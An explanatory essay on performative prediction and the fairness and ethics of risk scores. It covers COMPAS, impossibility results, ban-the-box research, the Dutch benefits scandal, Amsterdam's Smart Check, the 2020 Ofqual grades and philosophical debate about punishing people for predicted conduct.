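In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and change the result. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate forecast must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

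The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the probability of the outcome jump, as may happen when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a forecast of 50% or less makes an event one percentage point more likely than the forecast, and a higher forecast makes it one point less likely. Every forecast is then wrong by one point. For example, a forecast of 50% leads to a probability of 51%, and a forecast of 50.1% leads to 49.1%.

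Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still predict accurately by choosing between forecasts at random. In this example, forecasting 50% half the time and very slightly more the other half gives an average outcome that matches the average forecast. The general method repeatedly makes predictions, observes the results and updates the model, then picks at random among the resulting versions. With enough data, its predictions are as close to calibrated as the forecaster likes, both overall and for many different kinds of people. The proof allows outcomes to depend on predictions in any way, including through thresholds, but assumes that people don't change their features in response to the model.

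Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be almost worthless. In the example, the calibrated forecaster always predicts about 50%, and the event happens about half the time. The squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible for any forecast here, and the predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, and forecasting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. The squared error would be 0.01 in either case.

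If the event is a loan default, these last two forecasts are equally accurate, but one prevents nearly all defaults and the other causes nearly everyone to default. A lender who judges forecasts only by accuracy has no reason to prefer the first. Someone has to decide which outcome is better and include that in the model's objective.

Choosing randomly between the two forecasts also creates a problem when the decision threshold lies between them, because two people with identical records could be treated differently by chance.

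### Performative power

How far a prediction can move outcomes depends on who makes it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's ability to change people's behaviour or outcomes through its algorithm. Let z(u) be the data about person u under the firm's present model, and z_f(u) the data if the firm switched to model f. The firm's performative power is

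P = the largest possible average of distance(z(u), z_f(u)), over all the models f it could use

Suppose our lender, whose borrowers now default 20% of the time, could use any prediction from 0% to 40%. The default rate would then range from 10% to 30%. If we measure distance by the change in the chance of default, the lender's performative power is 10 percentage points.

Performative power limits, up to a constant, how much accuracy a firm can gain by steering people. A firm with almost none can do little better than fit its model to existing data. Researchers can estimate a lower bound on performative power by measuring the effect of a single change to the algorithm, without defining the firm's market or knowing its prices.

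In Hardt and colleagues' model of people who adapt to a score, a monopoly has the most performative power, because people will go to as much trouble to be accepted as the service is worth to them. Tailoring decisions to each person adds to this power, and alternatives to the service reduce it. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has this power, because customers can switch instead of adapting.

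Real lenders are not perfect substitutes, and a borrower gains less from shopping around if every lender uses the same credit score. Defendants are in an even weaker position, because they can't take their case to a court that uses a different risk tool.

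## Are the scores fair between groups?

The best-known dispute over whether risk scores are fair between groups concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Both had figures to support their claims because they defined fairness differently.

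### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), opens with two petty thefts in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman took a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when the owner's mother came running. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had stolen $86 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for another theft.

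Two cases can't establish that a tool is biased, but the journalists also had data on thousands of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and compares the predictions with new arrests over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
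| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a new arrest, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica's complaint is based on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to get a low-risk label. Northpointe's defence is based on the last row, which shows that the higher-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were correct for each group, but pointed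 out that the errors differed greatly between the groups.

The data contain an error, though it doesn't settle the dispute. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people with no new arrest, so it kept too many people with a new arrest. The base rates in the table and the percentages in its last row are therefore too high. The false positive rates don't change, because they include only people with no new arrest.

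### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of equality conflict whenever base rates differ. The argument connects each group's base rate, p, and false positive rate, FPR, through two other quantities:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of future reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend.

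Correctly flagged people make up p × TPR of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so wrongly flagged people make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the share who would not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups of a hundred people each have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in both groups.

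| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. Morgenstern and Roth prove that a tool can have the same error rates and equally reliable predictions in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never makes a mistake.

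The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from Black defendants' higher true positive rate (72% against 52%), and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV. Base rates therefore account for much of the gap but not all of it, although one would expect a higher true positive rate in a group whose scores are higher overall.

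Flagging the same share of each group doesn't avoid the conflict. A tool flags p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of a group. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% in both groups, it would flag 50% of the group with the higher base rate and 46% of the other. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, a January 2026 paper, proves that a tool can have both equal flagging rates and equal error rates only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool flags people at random.

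### Which kind of equality matters

The case for equal error rates starts with the harm that mistakes do to people. If a higher-risk label had meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who had no new arrest would have spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who had none. Criminal history doesn't fully explain this gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. Morgenstern and Roth think equal error rates make most sense when an algorithm makes the decision itself, since its mistakes then harm people directly. Jung and colleagues' deterrence argument also supports equal error rates under certain conditions.

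Critics reply that the false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the tool scores them. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,640 Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen to 23%, the same as for white defendants, though nobody would have been better off.

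Equalising the false positive rates can also mean missing many more people who reoffend. To match the white false positive rate for Black defendants while keeping the positive predictive value the same for both groups, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Chouldechova considers it better in some cases to use a different threshold for each group and let the meaning of the label differ slightly between them. But then a court would treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race.

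Equal calibration appeals to people who use the scores, because a judge who sees a 60% risk needs it to mean 60% whoever the defendant is. Morgenstern and Roth favour this kind of standard for scores that inform a human decision. However, a discriminatory score can pass the test. A lender could ignore applicants' own payment records and give everybody the average default risk of their neighbourhood. If Black and white applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The lender could still refuse many reliable Black borrowers because it chose to ignore the records that set them apart from their neighbours.

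Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) defended using a single risk threshold for everyone. People with the same risk get the same treatment under this policy, and a court that can detain only a certain number of people prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest. Using the Broward data, they estimated that equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by about 7% compared with a single threshold.

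Developers may be able to make error rates more equal with less loss of accuracy if they look for a fairer model from the start, because many different models can be almost equally accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. Among simple points-based models that scored within 1% of the best, the researchers found one whose error rates differed by at most 5% between any two groups. If base rates differ, the conflict in the formula remains, but a developer who never looks for such a model may accept a larger gap in error rates than necessary.

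Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that all these proposals miss the source of the problem, which is prediction itself. Prediction relies on the future resembling the past, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrests will give Black people higher scores. Mayson compares an algorithm to a mirror. Adjusting its output distorts the reflection, and going back to judges' intuition replaces a clear mirror with a cloudy one. Mayson recommends that the state stop using predictions to justify coercion when it can't measure the relevant risk without racial distortion. When it can, Mayson wants it to respond to high risk with support wherever possible.

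This convincingly explains why technical corrections achieve so little, but a judge still faces a difficult decision about a defendant who may be dangerous tonight. Support can reduce the number of people a court detains, but it does not help the court decide whom to detain. Identifying people at risk also does not guarantee that they get useful help, as the Wisconsin schools found.

The case for a single threshold is strongest when the model is trained to predict the outcome that matters and the records measure that outcome equally well in every group. If either condition fails, two people with the same score may have different risks.

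### Biased targets and proxies

Rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures under which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data record many offenders as people who did not reoffend. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a third in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 15% and 10%. A model that predicts rearrest well would rate the first group as riskier, and a calibration check against the same records would not reveal the error.

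Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer can be misleading, because a fairer model may predict rearrest less accurately without being any worse at predicting crime. They estimate that COMPAS scores were 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants than for other people with similar recorded characteristics. They also found that a standard model could widen the gap in its training data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk in that data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions.

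The article's criticism of the target is sound, but it doesn't show that a fairer model predicts crime better. Mayson points out that we generally don't know how often people in each group really offend, so an adjusted model may match neither the records nor actual offending. The results also count against the proposed remedy. A model that equalised the groups' chances of a favourable label increased the number of Black defendants wrongly labelled high-risk, under the article's own definitions, from 107 to 250.

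Bias can also enter through a model's inputs. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about something else, as a postcode may about ethnicity. So removing race from the inputs doesn't remove race's influence, and removing every input related to race could leave little to predict with. Mayson adds that if the outcome being predicted is more common in one group, an accurate model will still reproduce that difference from whatever inputs remain.

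Leaving group membership out of a model can make it less fair. Morgenstern and Roth imagine a university that judges applicants partly by how many advanced science courses they took. Taking none is a bad sign at a rich school that offers many, but it isn't evidence about talent at a poor school that offers none. A single model that doesn't include applicants' schools will mostly fit the larger group. If most applicants come from the rich school, the model will penalise talented pupils from the poor school for missing courses they couldn't have taken.

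### When employers can't see the record

Policymakers have also tried hiding records of past acts. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from including a tick-box question about criminal convictions on application forms, though employers can usually still check later. The laws are meant to give people with convictions a chance to make a good impression first, but they also prevent other applicants from showing on the form that they have none.

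Suppose 30% of the applicants in one group have a criminal record, compared with 10% in another. An employer that sees the records can treat all applicants without one the same way, whichever group they belong to. If the records are hidden, the employer may guess from an applicant's group instead, and applicants in the first group who have no record lose the evidence that distinguished them from those who do.

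Agan and Starr (2018) studied laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one, so applicants with records did face the disadvantage the laws address. But among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Because the researchers assigned names and records at random, this is strong evidence that employers replaced the missing information with assumptions about race. The study measured only callbacks, though, and some of those employers might have hired differently after an interview.

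The evidence on employment is less settled. Doleac and Hansen (2020) found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. When Burton and Wasser corrected the coding of some of the laws, the effect remained in the survey Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but a much larger survey showed no clear effect. Rose studied Seattle's law and found little change in the jobs or earnings of people with convictions, the group it was meant to help.

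Bans on employers' use of credit reports raise the same problem. Bartik and Nelson estimated that state bans reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by roughly 7% to 15%. Clifford and Shoag found that employment rose in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but employers started asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse overall.

Bans that hide criminal records from employers can help some people who have a record, but they can also harm people without one who belong to a group that employers distrust, because evidence of how someone has acted is sometimes their best defence against a stereotype. This harm depends on employers judging applicants by race, so a ban would work better if regulators could detect and stop that. Hiding the record from a hiring model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since the model could give more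 weight to features correlated with a conviction, such as a long gap between jobs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Welfare agencies use risk scores to decide which claims to investigate. The Dutch tax authorities scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was a risk factor. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

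The model was only part of the cause. It helped choose whom to check, but officials then treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded that parents repay the whole benefit. A model with equal error rates would have spread this treatment more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but it would not have made the treatment less unjust.

The government has also had trouble identifying the victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper investigation which found that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more each in compensation to at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials ignored internal warnings while real victims waited longer for help. The ministry won't reclaim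 the money. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on each group. It measured this by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged.

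Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the first version's results depended on the measure of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
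| Wrongly flagged, among everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating, and because these base rates differ, the measures were bound to conflict. The rates are doubtful because they come from past decisions by caseworkers, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

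The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew too.

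In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly any better at finding applicants who warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot in November, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project.

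Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. With so few applications, some of the change could be due to chance.

The failure is still informative because Amsterdam took unusual care. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, published the model's inputs, and compared the model with its own caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that this decision troubled one of the model's developers. A city can stop using a biased model more easily than it can stop relying on biased staff, partly because the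 model's errors are easier to count.

The Dutch benefits agency has tried something closer to Mayson's proposal. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, and has offered them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). But national auditors warned in 2025 that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes, so the agency could use what parents had said against them.

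## Is it wrong to treat a person according to what they are predicted to do?

Even when a score is accurate and treats groups fairly, many people feel that a court wrongs a defendant by acting on it. They often say that this violates the defendant's right to be treated as an individual. That can't simply be a right to personalised treatment, since COMPAS, with its many inputs, is much more personalised than a law that sets the same sentence for every theft. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that the defendant wants the court to respond to their own actions, whereas a score reflects how similar people have acted. Several arguments could support this complaint, and they don't all apply to the same decisions.

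### The person has not done it

1. It is wrong to punish people for acts they have not committed.
2. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a high risk score punishes the offender for future crimes.
3. So it is wrong to lengthen a sentence because of a high risk score.

ProPublica's article on COMPAS describes such a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecutor and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later said the sentence would probably have been 18 months without COMPAS, and reduced it by six months to match.

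In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) argues that lengthening a sentence because of predicted reoffending is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that courts may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. A thief's high risk of stealing again doesn't make the first theft any worse.

Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, replies that the argument confuses blame for a past act with prevention of future ones. A fact that reduces blame can strengthen the case for prevention. Young offenders, for example, are usually less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend. On this view, a court can confine someone to prevent a crime without condemning them for it, much as a health authority can quarantine a traveller without blaming them for being infectious.

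But quarantine doesn't have to take place in a prison, and it isn't part of a criminal sentence. Zilly would have served the extra six months in the same prison and under the same sentence as his time for the theft, so they seem to be punishment, whatever the judge's reason for adding them. The argument is therefore strong against lengthening sentences beyond what the crime deserves, but it has little force against a lender, who can refuse a loan without accusing the applicant of having defaulted.

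### The person could still choose otherwise

1. To respect people as agents, we must treat their future choices as open.
2. Imposing a burden because of a predicted choice treats that choice as already made.
3. So imposing such a burden fails to respect the person.

Jorgensen quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought it unjust to detain someone because of a prediction, however accurate. Antony Duff, another legal philosopher, accepts that an observer may think a member of some group very likely to offend, but he still thinks the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Sabera adds that people can reflect on their desires and control them, so even someone with a strong desire for violence may never act on it.

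The second premise is the weak point. A defendant with a 60% risk of missing court has a 40% chance of attending, so the score rules out neither. Even when we confidently predict what a person will do, we can accept that they have a choice. We expect an honest friend to return a borrowed book because we think the friend will choose to, and few people would find that insulting.

Jorgensen's version of the argument survives this objection. Predicting someone's choice may be harmless, but using the prediction to harm them requires resilient evidence, which new information is unlikely to overturn. Suppose a defendant's file suggests a 60% risk of missing court. The judge then learns that the defendant's sister will drive them there, and the risk falls to 20%. The first estimate wasn't resilient, even if it was well calibrated, so jailing someone on that basis without asking further questions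 would be reckless.

It is important that people can challenge predictions about them. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, worries that risk tools turn a defendant into "merely a predicted object" and proposes stronger rights to contest the tools. Slobogin, who supports the tools, also wants offenders to be able to correct errors and present evidence that the score omits, such as a completed treatment programme.

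Jorgensen points out that Duff's presumption no longer applies once a court has convicted someone, because that person's own conduct has defeated it. The presumption therefore can't explain what is wrong with using risk scores in sentencing.

### The person is judged by what others did

1. Nobody should bear a burden because of what other people did.
2. A score depends on what other people did.
3. So nobody should bear a burden because of a score.

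The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that all judgement relies on inference from other cases. We believe an eyewitness because people who saw things in similar conditions have usually been right. Liu and Liang (2020) quote Schauer's claim that what looks like individualised analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". If the third argument ruled out every such inference, a court could hardly convict anyone.

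Schauer also defends generalisations that are false of most members of a group. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) describes one of his examples: pit bulls made up about 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. Most pit bulls never attack anyone, yet Schauer thinks a law that singles out the breed can be reasonable. (A pit bull, unlike a defendant, has no claim to be presumed law-abiding.)

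In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) accept that all evidence relies on generalisations but argue that profiles don't belong in criminal trials. They discuss a 1994 case against two brothers of Hmong ancestry in Minneapolis, where police data linked 95% of drug-smuggling cases to Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. Dividing 95 by 6 gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. If the other evidence made guilt 50% likely, the brothers' ancestry would seem to raise this to 94%.

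Di Bello and colleagues object that the ratio applies to the claim that someone has smuggled drugs at some time, while the court must decide whether the brothers committed this particular crime. Crimes of the same type differ in place, method and timing, and the people who commit them may differ too. Nobody knows what share of people who commit crimes like this one are Hmong, so the ratio for this crime is unknown. A sighting of the defendant near the scene, by contrast, concerns a particular time and place.

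A profile seems to provide at least some evidence about a particular crime. A detective who knows only that a burglary has occurred could sensibly start with local people who have burglary convictions. But as Di Bello and colleagues suggest, the distinction between a type of crime and a particular one helps explain why people object less to profiles in bail hearings. A bail judge asks whether the defendant will commit any new offence, and a profile bears directly on that.

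The argument about other people's conduct is therefore too broad to show that risk scores are wrong in general. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly similarly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals doesn't adequately explain why stereotyping is wrong when it is.

### Grades for exams nobody sat

Hundreds of thousands of pupils in England had reason to make this complaint in 2020, when the government cancelled the summer exams because of Covid. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used a model to adjust the grades. For most classes, the model started with the grades that earlier pupils at the same school had got in that subject, and adjusted for differences between the earlier and current pupils' previous exam results. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order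 of the teachers' rankings.

If one in twenty of a school's chemistry pupils usually failed, the lowest-ranked pupil in a similar class of twenty would probably fail too, even if the teacher had predicted a pass. An exceptional pupil could also miss out on a top grade if the school had no history of them. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

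When the A-level results (the grades universities use for admission) came out, nearly 40% were lower than the teachers' estimates. Four days later, the government abandoned the model and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade.

The teachers' grades were also predictions, so switching to them wouldn't have solved the problem if the problem had been that nobody had sat the exam. But the teachers had based their estimates largely on each pupil's own work, while the model relied heavily on other pupils' results. This suggests that people care how much of a prediction comes from their own conduct, even if they can't object to every generalisation. The teachers' grades were also much more generous, which probably explains part of their popularity. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

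If the model had correctly predicted the grade every pupil would have got, universities would have had little to complain about, because they use grades mainly to forecast how applicants will do. But a grade also records something a pupil has achieved, and correctly predicting that a pupil would have achieved it doesn't mean that they did. For the same reason, officials who cancel a race don't give the medal to the favourite, however likely that runner was to win.

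### The person could not have avoided the predictor

1. It is unfair to impose a burden on people because of facts they could not avoid.
2. Many scores use such facts, including age, family background and childhood neighbourhood.
3. So it is unfair to impose burdens because of those scores.

When a tool uses people's past misfortunes to make predictions about them, one misfortune can lead to another. According to *Algorithms that predict crime are watching* (Dancy, 2024), prisons in New South Wales use a tool that can help keep people from getting parole, and its inputs include financial problems, frequent changes of address and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. The inputs to OASys, a sentencing tool used in the UK, include whether an offender has been a victim of domestic violence. A medical questionnaire that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe opioids includes a question for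 female patients about whether they suffered sexual abuse as children.

Dancy argues that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have real options, meaning options they have the knowledge and resources to pursue. This would limit the facts a court could use but would not rule out prediction altogether.

Slobogin's best reply is that courts already consider facts offenders did not choose when deciding how much blame they deserve. Von Hirsch, a leading critic of punishment based on risk, has himself proposed shorter sentences for all young offenders. Slobogin argues that this leniency means older offenders are treated more harshly because of their age. Ignoring unchosen facts would also make predictions less accurate. A court might have to treat an anxious older woman and a young man with psychopathic tendencies as equally dangerous because each had one previous conviction.

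The comparison with leniency isn't quite right. If a 40-year-old deserves three years and a 19-year-old deserves two for the same crime, a three-year sentence gives the older offender no more than they deserve. Adding a year because someone's parents divorced is different, since the divorce didn't make the crime worse. The point about accuracy is harder to answer, because the victims of a crime that a court could have prevented couldn't avoid their misfortune any more than the offender could avoid the divorce.

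Jorgensen makes avoidability part of a broader account, in which the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. Statistics are acceptable, but one person's wrongdoing can't justify imposing extra costs on another. A fact used to predict crime must meet three conditions:

- people must be able to control it, and law-abiding people must have a real chance of avoiding it
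- the public must know that the state uses it and roughly how
- any extra burdens that people can't avoid must bring larger benefits to those same people

If the rules are published, people can see what will count against them and act accordingly. For example, someone who knows that buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser attracts police attention can avoid buying it or explain why they need it. Publishing such a rule discourages criminals from preparing an attack and helps innocent people avoid suspicion, though it may also help criminals avoid attention.

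These conditions exclude age, race and gender, as well as signs of disadvantage such as postcode, income and friends' arrest records. Under them, the Public Safety Assessment's points for missed court dates look acceptable if defendants could have attended, but its points for being 22 or younger don't. Jorgensen doubts that a tool without the excluded facts would predict street crime well enough to be useful. He sees more promise in predicting financial crime, where suspects are usually better off and extra scrutiny does them less harm.

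Since the right concerns burdens rather than statistics, decisions that involve no prediction tool can also violate it. Jorgensen's example is cash bail, which is typically set at about $10,000. People jailed because they can't pay have a median income of about $15,000 a year, so they stay in jail over an amount that a richer defendant could pay.

Sabera thinks Jorgensen concedes too much by setting conditions on which facts may justify a harsher penalty before establishing that any prediction may do so. Sabera also argues that facts apparently under a person's control often aren't. For example, COMPAS includes a question about how often people feel discouraged, and discrimination can make them feel that way more often. Jorgensen could exclude that question too, so the two disagree mainly about whether predictions should affect punishment at all.

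### Prediction within the limits of desert

Slobogin's proposal offers a way to test that disagreement. The law would set a range of sentences an offender could deserve for each crime. A parole board would have to release the offender after the shortest sentence in that range unless a statistical tool found a high risk of violent crime. If burglary deserved two to four years, most burglars would leave after two. A high-risk burglar could serve up to four years but no longer, however dangerous they seemed.

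Slobogin wants to use prediction to reduce the number of people in prison. Researchers who examined prison populations in three US states estimated that about half the prisoners could go free if danger to the public were the only reason to hold them. At present, judges are often free to ignore prediction tools. A 2016 study in Virginia found that judges there still imprisoned 42% of the people recommended for an alternative.

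Sabera's main principle doesn't clearly rule this out. Negative retributivism prohibits punishment beyond what someone deserves, and the high-risk burglar gets no more than that. Sabera even accepts that the theory leaves some room for considering future consequences. The remaining objection is about equality. A 20-year-old and a 45-year-old could commit the same burglary and, because of their ages, one could serve two years and the other four. Whether that is unfair depends on whether offenders are entitled only to avoid excessive punishment, or also to receive the same punishment as others who are equally guilty.

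Slobogin denies that the younger burglar would serve longer because of age. In his view, age would only be evidence of a future choice, just as being near a crime scene can be evidence of a past one without being blameworthy. This defence is harder to sustain for the Virginia tool, which could recommend prison for a man under 21 with one previous conviction. The comparison with past crimes also has an important limit, because a suspect can show that someone else committed a burglary, but a prisoner can't offer similar proof about one predicted for next year.

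Slobogin's scheme also faces a practical difficulty, because it would need tools built and tested for decisions about sentence length. *Punishing Risk* (2018) reports that the creators of existing tools explicitly warn that they didn't design them for that purpose.

### Punishments and prices

Schauer distinguishes decisions that can come in degrees from those that are all or nothing. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book on profiling, he discusses a famous puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 501 of whom got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator at random. The claim is more likely than not to be correct, but it seems unjust to make that person pay. A statistician might suggest charging all 1,000 spectators about half the ticket price. The organisers would then get roughly what they were owed, but 499 people who owed nothing would also have to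 pay.

Insurance works much like this, and most people accept it. But if a defendant is 70% likely to have committed an assault that carries ten years in prison, almost nobody would want the court to impose seven. Schauer attributes this reluctance to the value we place on liberty. In *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, a review of Schauer's book, Sugden complains that Schauer supports statistical evidence in civil cases without extending the argument to criminal ones. The harm a mistake does seems a good enough reason for the difference, since losing seven years in prison is far worse for an innocent person than losing half the price of a ticket is for the spectators.

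Insurance also differs from punishment because somebody has to pay for the crashes, whereas a court can avoid punishing someone for other people's crimes by not punishing them. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young drivers, who cost an average of $1,500 a year, and older drivers, who cost $500. If it charges by age, a careful young driver pays for other young people's crashes. If it charges everyone $1,000, older drivers help pay for those crashes too. No way of setting premiums spares everyone from paying for other people's conduct, so that complaint alone can't show that pricing by age is wrong.

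Preventive detention falls between the two. Releasing a dangerous person puts potential victims at risk, but detention takes away nearly all of someone's freedom. Sabera asks whether it would be right to kill the young Hitler to prevent his crimes, and answers that nobody may punish or incapacitate a person merely for possible future harm. Yet Sabera allows detention in rare cases when someone's own actions suggest a grave threat, because a person can deserve detention for posing such a threat. A simpler justification is that preparing a serious attack is already wrong, and many legal systems treat it as a crime. The hard case is someone who has prepared nothing but has an extremely high score. Sabera would leave that person free, and anyone who disagrees needs to explain why an innocent person should bear the whole burden of other people's safety.

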